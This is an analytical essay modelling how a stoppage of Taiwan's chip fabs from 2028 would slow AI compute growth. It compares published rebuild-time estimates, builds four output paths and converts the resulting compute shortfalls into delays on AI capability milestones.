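The first fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production, including over three years of construction. The second should reach volume production less than a year after its equipment arrives, because TSMC already has a trained workforce on the site and makes 3 nm chips in Taiwan. If the fifth fab takes as long to build as the first, it will open around mid-2030. Wei's estimate of two to three years would put its opening between late 2028 and late 2029.

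The year of the shock also matters. If Taiwan's fabs stopped in early 2028, the second Arizona fab should already be running and the third should be installing machines. Those projects could deliver chips within about a year, while a fab ordered after the shock would not open before 2030.

TSMC's Arizona fab is evidence that companies can make leading-edge chips outside Taiwan at good yields. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, doubted this and called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility", according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. But TSMC started the fab with an established process and could call on experienced engineers in Taiwan. A company rebuilding after a war might have neither, so Arizona's record is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

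### Published estimates of replacement time

Published estimates range from 20 months to 15 years, but they measure different things.

The 20-month figure comes from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post cites a report for the figure, with a link, but doesn't name the report or give any of its assumptions. The figure is how long other firms would need to "catch up to TSMC", which could mean matching its technology or its volume. Since even one fab takes two to three years to build, according to Wei, 20 months is too short to replace TSMC's volume. It is more plausible as the time a rival needs to match TSMC's current process.

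Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the delay to AI rather than the time needed to replace fabs. In their paper, they argue that China would need years to rebuild the supply chains behind TSMC's fabs, even after a quick, bloodless invasion. In replies to readers, they said that losing TSMC would probably delay transformative AI by a few years. Nvidia would have to bid for capacity at Samsung, adapt its designs, have new masks made and fix early yield problems. Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts, and the industry would have to build new fabs. They added that moving to Samsung would not help if AI companies had already filled its fabs by then.

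Varas and colleagues estimate that building enough capacity elsewhere to replace Taiwan's foundries, including those that make mature chips, would take at least three years and $350 billion. This estimate applies only to a permanent loss. For a complete one-year stoppage, they estimate that foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association was asking for public subsidies at the time and had reason to stress the cost of a disaster, but three years is low compared with actual construction times.

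The $350 billion cost estimate is out of date. TSMC now plans to spend three quarters of that amount, $265 billion, in Arizona alone, which would provide only a minority of its advanced capacity. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the latest addition pays for at least four more 2 nm fabs and for packaging plants.

In the RAND report *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) similarly estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to offset the loss of Taiwan. They call their assumptions about machines, permits and labour optimistic. Their study centred on an exercise in which officials and business people responded to a simulated Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. Few of the players knew beforehand how long new fabs take to build.

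According to Tom's Hardware, a researcher at the bureau that runs the Hsinchu science park warned that one missile there could stop new iPhones for three years. That seems unlikely after a single strike, because TSMC also makes 3 nm and 5 nm chips in Tainan, but three years would be reasonable if Taiwan lost all its leading-edge fabs.

The 15-year estimate comes from Jordan Schneider, who writes a newsletter on China and technology. In 2022 he predicted that global production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years" if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry. He gave no calculation, but cited the time needed to replace fabs, machines and engineering skills. One of the two experts he interviewed, who was from the Semiconductor Industry Association, thought the industry would be at least a decade behind.

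We can check the depth of that fall against unit sales, which grew about 7% a year from 1998 to 2018. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 31% of the world's less-advanced chips, which make up most of the units sold. That would take unit sales back only to about 2013. In its war scenario, production outside China falls by 65% in industries that use such chips. If unit sales also fell by 65%, they would return to about their 2003 level. A fall as deep as Schneider's is therefore plausible if a war also cripples fabs outside Taiwan, but not if only Taiwan's fabs are lost.

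His 15-year figure is much harder to support. It holds only if the surviving chipmakers go without Taiwanese materials and parts for over a decade, and companies have adapted to such losses faster. Ukraine and Russia supplied 40–50% of the world's neon before the 2022 invasion. Chipmakers responded to the invasion by using less neon, recycling more and finding other suppliers. Varas and colleagues expected new plants to replace a lost source of one important etching gas in two to three years.

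#### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from how the estimates define recovery. Matching TSMC's process takes less time than matching its volume, and none of the estimates covers a return to the pre-shock trend. They also differ on whether TSMC's engineers would be available and whether Samsung and Intel could keep operating without Taiwanese supplies. Two to five years is the most credible range for regaining the pre-shock volume, because it fits how long past fabs have taken to build. Recovering in two years would require toolmakers to deliver on time and experienced staff to run the new fabs.

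Capacity outside Taiwan has grown since most of these estimates appeared. In 2021 Varas and colleagues estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share of advanced capacity is now nearer 62%. Part of that fall reflects broader definitions of "advanced", but fabs in Arizona and Intel's newer fabs have also added capacity. They make a complete halt in leading-edge production less likely and give the industry somewhere to train staff.

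Further growth in Arizona will help only gradually. If Arizona's share of TSMC's advanced capacity rises from under 10% to 15% and the foundries keep their current shares, the share of capacity that would survive a loss of Taiwan rises from about 38% to 41%. If Arizona's share reached 30%, 52% would survive. Vision of Humanity cites a projection that American fab capacity of all kinds will rise by 203% by 2032, but still expects Taiwan to be critical for the most advanced chips.

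### Could production catch up with its trend?

High prices are one reason to expect catch-up. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) attributes slow investment in older chips to low returns. AI chips earn far more, so low returns would not hold back expansion here, and TSMC has already raised its investment from $41 billion in 2025 to a planned $60–64 billion in 2026. After a disaster, the surviving producers could charge even more, which would give them a stronger reason to expand.

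Governments would probably pay as well. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) lists roughly $300 billion in government incentives worldwide, including $39 billion for manufacturing in the United States. Governments committed this money without having lost any leading-edge fabs, and would presumably offer more if they lost dozens. Public guarantees could also reassure companies that were hesitant to expand, as Dow was after the 1993 resin explosion.

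Much of the industry's knowledge would survive, too. Nvidia, Google and AMD would still have their chip designs, and ASML, Samsung and Intel would continue their research. New fabs could start with the latest process instead of recreating the one Taiwan lost. In that case, each new wafer would provide more compute than the wafer it replaced.

However, money can't quickly replace experience. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few people have. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies with billions of dollars to spend have so far failed to catch up with TSMC, which has said it will keep its research and most advanced production in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plans now include a research centre, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase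 in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026), but the centre will take time to have an effect. Engineers find the causes of defects by processing large numbers of wafers and adjusting hundreds of steps, so a new producer can't reach a high yield through research alone.

Demand might also fall. Bloomberg Economics warns that a war over Taiwan could crash the stock market and cut AI investment, just when chipmakers would need customers to commit to new fabs. Even in the boom of early 2026, Wei told investors he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real.

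The limited supply of lithography machines is the strongest argument against a full catch-up. If ASML is already making as many machines as it can, higher prices mainly determine who gets them. To regain the trend, the industry would need ASML to deliver more machines than it would have without the disaster, until the extra machines had replaced all the lost ones. ASML could eventually expand, but only if its suppliers did too.

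Rivals might therefore match TSMC's lost process within a few years, while total production stayed below its trend for much longer. Production would return to trend more easily if weak demand had slowed growth before the shock, because the trend would be rising less steeply and toolmakers would have spare capacity. A slowdown caused by a shortage of lithography machines, which Europe 2031 forecasts, would not help.

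### Plausible shapes for a blockade, damaged fabs and destroyed fabs

| Event | Initial loss of advanced chips | Time to regain the pre-shock level | Plausible shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade that ends with the fabs intact | About 60% | Four months to a year | Temporary outage, or a growth pause of similar length |
| Repairable damage to many fabs | 60% or more | Six months to three years | Growth pause, perhaps with partial catch-up |
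| Destroyed or permanently inaccessible fabs | 60–75% | Two to five years, possibly longer | Deep drop and long pause, then growth from a lower level, with slower growth possible |

The US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute class a blockade as a disruption of four to ten months. Production would take a little longer to recover because new wafers spend about three months in the fab. Output could then return to its trend quickly only if TSMC and its rivals had kept building fabs in the meantime. If the trend is 2.5-fold annual growth and output regained only its pre-shock level, it would be 26% below trend after four months and 53% below after ten.

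If the damage is repairable, the six months that Naka took to recover is a sensible minimum. Taiwan would need the kind of outside help that Renesas had, but at many sites at once. The maximum is about three years, because a company could build a new fab if repairs would take longer. Output is unlikely to return straight to its earlier trend, since repairs would take engineers and machines away from new fabs. It could partly catch up later if the lithography machines survive.

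If the fabs were destroyed, the shock could not be a temporary outage. A simple level drop, where growth resumes immediately at its old rate, is also unlikely because the industry would have to wait for machines and new buildings. Output would probably fall, partly recover as designers moved to Samsung and Intel, and then rise again as new fabs opened. The pause in growth would probably be shorter than Huawei's five years. If Taiwan's engineers were also lost, slower growth would become the main concern, because the industry would lack many of the people who develop each new process.

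## Putting the shock into an AI timeline model

Most AI forecasts leave out a war over Taiwan, and those that include one tend not to model how its effects would unfold over time. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost by 2043. One is a 70% chance that war does not derail progress, with an invasion of Taiwan as the main example. The product is 0.4%, or about 0.6% without the war factor.

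This treatment works only if a war would push AI past 2043. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected the loss of TSMC to cost only a few years. A three-year delay changes their answer only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 2040 and 2043. (Their 30% chance of derailment also covers other wars, which could do wider damage.)

To get a date instead of a yes or no, a forecaster can keep the installed chips in the model and cut only the flow of new ones, starting on the day of the invasion. If the cut is permanent but growth then resumes, the shock is a level drop. The forecaster is still assuming the shape of the shock rather than estimating it.

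*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters rarely mention a conflict that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post says that a model may exclude such events, but that forecasters should state the exclusion and estimate how likely the events are.

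The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has partly done this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its main model, which predicts AI abilities from "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the gains from better software). The model allows for slower compute growth as chip production, investment and energy reach their limits. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then moved his own dates later to allow for unknown errors and data shortages, but did not list war among his main reasons.

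*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) clarified that its forecasts assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". This excludes government intervention, which the update gives as an example, and also war. The update gave no probability for either. It also made the model better suited to studying a shock, because the model now simulates the leading company's training run and can show the effect of a cut in compute. The user has to supply the compute path.

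### Four paths for chip output

Suppose Taiwan's fabs stop on 1 January 2028. Let the world's output of AI compute in 2027 be 100, and assume that without the shock it would grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for recent sales. Output in 2028 would then be 250. Taking away 60%, roughly Taiwan's share of advanced capacity, leaves 100, the same as in 2027.

Both numbers are uncertain. The loss could be nearer 50% if AI buyers outbid other customers, or 75% in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario. Growth may also be faster than 2.5-fold. The newsletter Import AI cites an estimate that American AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year. If world output grew threefold a year, losing 60% of it would erase ten months of growth instead of twelve.

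The four paths have the same output in 2028 and diverge in 2029. A past case suggests the size of each, but every case needs adjusting for leading-edge logic chips.

The catch-up path is based on the six-month recovery of Renesas' Naka factory and the two-year recovery of car production from the chip shortage. It returns to the trend only in 2030, because many Taiwanese fabs would have to restart at once while the trend kept rising. Output would have to grow almost fourfold a year for two years, which is plausible only if the fabs survive and companies keep building new ones during the stoppage.

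Huawei's phone business is the closest past case of a level drop. It lost about 80% of its shipments and regained only part of them. The chip industry would still have Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona site, so the path assumes a smaller loss of 60%. It also assumes surviving producers expand at the old rate from the first year.

The length of the growth pause is based on Huawei's wait of five years or more for a lost manufacturing process. Samsung and Intel should need less time, so output on this path stays flat for three years, through 2030. Three years is within the two-to-five-year range for replacing Taiwan's volume.

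The slower-growth path is based on hard drives, whose density growth fell from 40% to 20% a year. That roughly halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and the same halving turns 2.5-fold growth into about 1.6-fold. A technical limit slowed hard drives, but a slowdown after a war would probably come from the loss of engineers, so the hard-drive case only shows that a halving is possible.

| Year | No shock | Catch-up | Level drop | Slower growth | Growth pause |
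|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2029 | 625 | 395 | 250 | 160 | 100 |
| 2030 | 1,563 | 1,563 | 625 | 256 | 100 |
| 2031 | 3,906 | 3,906 | 1,563 | 410 | 250 |
| 2032 | 9,766 | 9,766 | 3,906 | 655 | 625 |

### Adding up the stock

The next step is to add up each year's output and subtract the chips that owners retire. Assume they retire 10% of the stock each year:

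stock at the end of the year = 0.9 × stock a year earlier + output during the year

The calculation also needs a starting stock. If output has been growing 2.5-fold a year and 90% of older chips survive each year, each year's chips make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 times as much of the stock as the next year's. The stock at the end of 2027 is therefore 100 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + …) = 100 ÷ 0.64, or about 156.

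By the end of 2028, the stock is 0.9 × 156 + 100 = 241 on all four paths. Without the shock it would have been 391. The formula for turning a shortfall into a delay then gives

ln(391 ÷ 241) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.53 years

The table repeats this for three and five years after the shock.

| Path | Stock, end of 2028 | Delay | Stock, end of 2030 | Delay | Stock, end of 2032 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
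| No shock | 391 | – | 2,441 | – | 15,259 | – |
| Catch-up | 241 | 0.5 years | 2,113 | 0.2 years | 14,993 | one week |
| Level drop | 241 | 0.5 years | 1,045 | 0.9 years | 6,159 | 1.0 years |
| Slower growth | 241 | 0.5 years | 595 | 1.5 years | 1,506 | 2.5 years |
| Growth pause | 241 | 0.5 years | 385 | 2.0 years | 1,162 | 2.8 years |

In the first year, the shape of the shock makes no difference, and the existing stock halves the delay. After five years, the delay could be anything from a week to almost three years. The growth pause causes the longest delay up to that point, but its delay is levelling off at three years. The delay from slower growth increases by about half a year every year and becomes longer than the pause's in 2033.

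The calculation leaves out chips already in production when the fabs stop. Those chips would reach buyers in the first months of 2028 and make the first-year delay a little shorter.

### From compute to ability

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a link between time horizon and compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

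They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Compute therefore affects the horizon both directly and through research. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate. In the model, this is possible only if one growth rate is a fixed multiple of the other, which gives the forecasting rule

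future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here means growth on a logarithmic scale, such as doublings per year. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this argument with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute rather than algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

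They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. If the flattening is real, each further gain in ability takes more compute, so delays grow, and one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

If compute would have grown at a constant rate without the shock, the multiple in the rule cancels out, and a compute stock one year behind its trend produces a time horizon one year behind its trend. The delays in the table above are then also delays in ability, provided that AI companies keep using the same share of their chips for research and training. They could shorten the delay in ability by moving chips from serving customers to research.

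The no-shock dates need updating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months. At the newer rate, models would reach one-month tasks, or about 167 working hours, around September 2027. A slowdown starting in 2028 would come too late to delay them, so the 2033 date is obsolete even if the method behind it is sound.

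A shock in January 2028 would affect longer tasks. A task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months from November 2026. A ten-year task needs 3.3 more doublings, which take another year. The table shows how long the shock would delay each, using the stock figures above and assuming steady growth within each year.

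| Path | One-year tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| Catch-up | 6 months late | 5 months late |
| Level drop | 8 months late | 11 months late |
| Slower growth | 10 months late | 22 months late |
| Growth pause | 14 months late | 32 months late |

These dates extend METR's trend far beyond the tasks it has measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length. That supports the rule for today's models but does not prove it holds for tasks lasting years.

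The growth rate of the time horizon is better established than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts a milestone's estimated date by about four months.

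A much larger correction may be necessary if the milestone is defined by real work rather than test performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A milestone that METR's tests place well before the shock could therefore come after it in practice.

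### If AI speeds up its own research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that research is limited by compute, not by the labour of people or AI systems. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changed the results little. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, their formula gives a 40% cut.

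AI researchers may matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these numbers.

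Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that compute growth had not accelerated over this period. If research were strictly limited by compute, the extra AI labour should have made little difference. This is strong evidence against using the Whitfill rule unchanged. The ratio in the rule has also shifted, because the time horizon now doubles about twice as often without a matching rise in compute growth. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit later, partly because some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales.

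Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so about 59% of current progress (1 ÷ 1.7) would happen without AI's help. A rough correction is to assume that the other 41% would continue unaffected by the shock. Every delay would then shrink to 59% of its size, and the growth pause would set progress back 1.7 years by the end of 2032 instead of 2.8.

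The real effect could be larger or smaller. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a shock would leave fewer of them running than planned. But if each improvement made AI better at research, progress could accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips.

The Whitfill rule also overstates the loss early in a pause, even if compute is the only limit, because it reduces progress as soon as compute growth falls. In the equations behind the rule, researchers with a constant stock of chips keep finding improvements, but progress gradually slows. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because it lasts only months when compute is growing fast, but it lasts longer when compute growth nearly stops.

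### Weighting the paths

A forecaster who can't tell which path the industry would follow can give each a probability. The following weights assume that Taiwan's fabs have already stopped for most of a year.

| Path | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 25% | Possible after a blockade that leaves the fabs intact |
| Level drop | 10% | Producers would probably have to wait for machines and buildings before growing again |
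| Slower growth | 20% | Requires a lasting loss of engineers or of new manufacturing processes |
| Growth pause | 45% | Fits both large-scale repairs and replacement |

These weights give an average delay of 1.3 years at the end of 2030 and 1.9 years at the end of 2032. The weights are judgments, and someone who thinks a blockade is much more likely than an invasion should put more weight on catch-up.

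It is safer to run the timeline model separately on each of the four compute paths and then combine the resulting dates than to average the compute stocks for 2032 first and convert the result. Averaging first gives a delay of only 1.2 years, because the catch-up path has more compute in that year than the other three together and so dominates the average despite its 25% weight. Running the paths separately also preserves the one-in-four chance of almost no delay.

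The forecaster then has to allow for the chance of no shock. The Manifold odds imply about a 15% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029. They do not include blockades, and an invasion might not stop the fabs for long, so 15% is only a placeholder for the chance of a shock. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2032 without a shock and 60% with one. The combined chance is 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 60%, or 77%.

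A shock with a 15% probability therefore hardly moves the median date of a forecast. It mainly makes late dates more likely. Multiplying 15% by the average delay of 1.9 years gives about three months, but adding three months to every date would be misleading, because there is no delay without a shock and an average delay of 1.9 years with one.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time on the growth-pause path.

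| Change | Delay at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years |
| Output stays flat for two years, or five, instead of three | 1.9 or 3.7 years |
| First-year loss of 50%, or 75%, instead of 60% | 2.6 or 3.3 years |
| Trend growth of 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | 3.3 years |
| No retirements, or 20% a year, instead of 10% | 2.7 or 2.9 years |
| 41% of AI progress continues regardless of the shock | 1.7 years |
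| Catch-up instead of a pause | one week |

The shape of the shock matters most, followed by the length of the pause and how much AI research depends on new chips. The retirement rate barely matters because older chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. The size of the initial loss, which gets much of the attention in discussions of Taiwan, changes the result by less than a year.

Trend growth has a larger effect on the level drop, whose delay doubles from one year to two if growth is 1.5-fold.

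### When the milestones come first

A shock can't delay a milestone that AI has already reached. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a shock in January 2028 has a roughly even chance of coming too late to delay that second milestone, so the average delay would be about half what it would be if the milestone were certain to come after the shock.

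If the shock came a year earlier, in January 2027, a milestone due in the middle of that year would be only six or seven months late on any of the four paths. The long-term shape of the shock would then hardly matter, and the forecaster would instead need to know how many chips the leading companies already had and how many were on their way.

The shape of the shock could matter again after the milestone. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI that automates its own research sometimes reaches superintelligence within months, but in other runs progress fades until companies add more compute. Losing fabs would lengthen that wait. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland expects faster progress after automation than the model shows, mainly because AI could speed up chip research and production. A forecaster who adds a war to the model should reconsider that adjustment, because AI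 would have far fewer fabs to work with.

The dates forecast without a shock can also change substantially. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after about three months of new evidence. That change is about half the average three-year delay in the worked example. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. A forecaster should rerun the shock whenever the baseline changes, rather than reuse an old result such as "two years later".

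### Common errors

When output grows 2.5-fold a year, losing 60% of output is the same as losing one year of growth. A modeller who enters both counts the loss twice, which leaves output at 16% of its trend and doubles the delay. This mistake is harder to spot when the baseline already includes part of the loss. The projection from Europe 2031 already allows for scarce lithography machines, so a modeller who uses it should not slow growth again for the same reason. Similarly, anyone who lowers compute for a war should not also multiply the final probability by the chance of avoiding war.

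Entering a 60% loss of production as a 60% loss of installed compute confuses a flow with a stock, and makes the model show a one-year delay on the first day. In the worked example, installed compute keeps growing during 2028, from 156 to 241, and is only half a year behind at the end of the year.

A return to the old level of output can be mistaken for a return to trend. All four paths produce as much compute in 2028 as in 2027, so a news report that output had "regained its pre-war level" would be accurate for each. Output would still be 60% below trend, and the delay five years later could be a week or almost three years, depending on the path.

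A forecaster who takes Naka's six months as the central estimate and allows a few months either way is treating one case as a distribution. That range describes how long it takes to repair one mature-chip factory after an earthquake. Adding TSMC's earthquakes would make the range look better supported, but those fabs were repairable too. The range for a compute shock should instead come from the different ways Taiwan could lose production, including those that destroy fabs.
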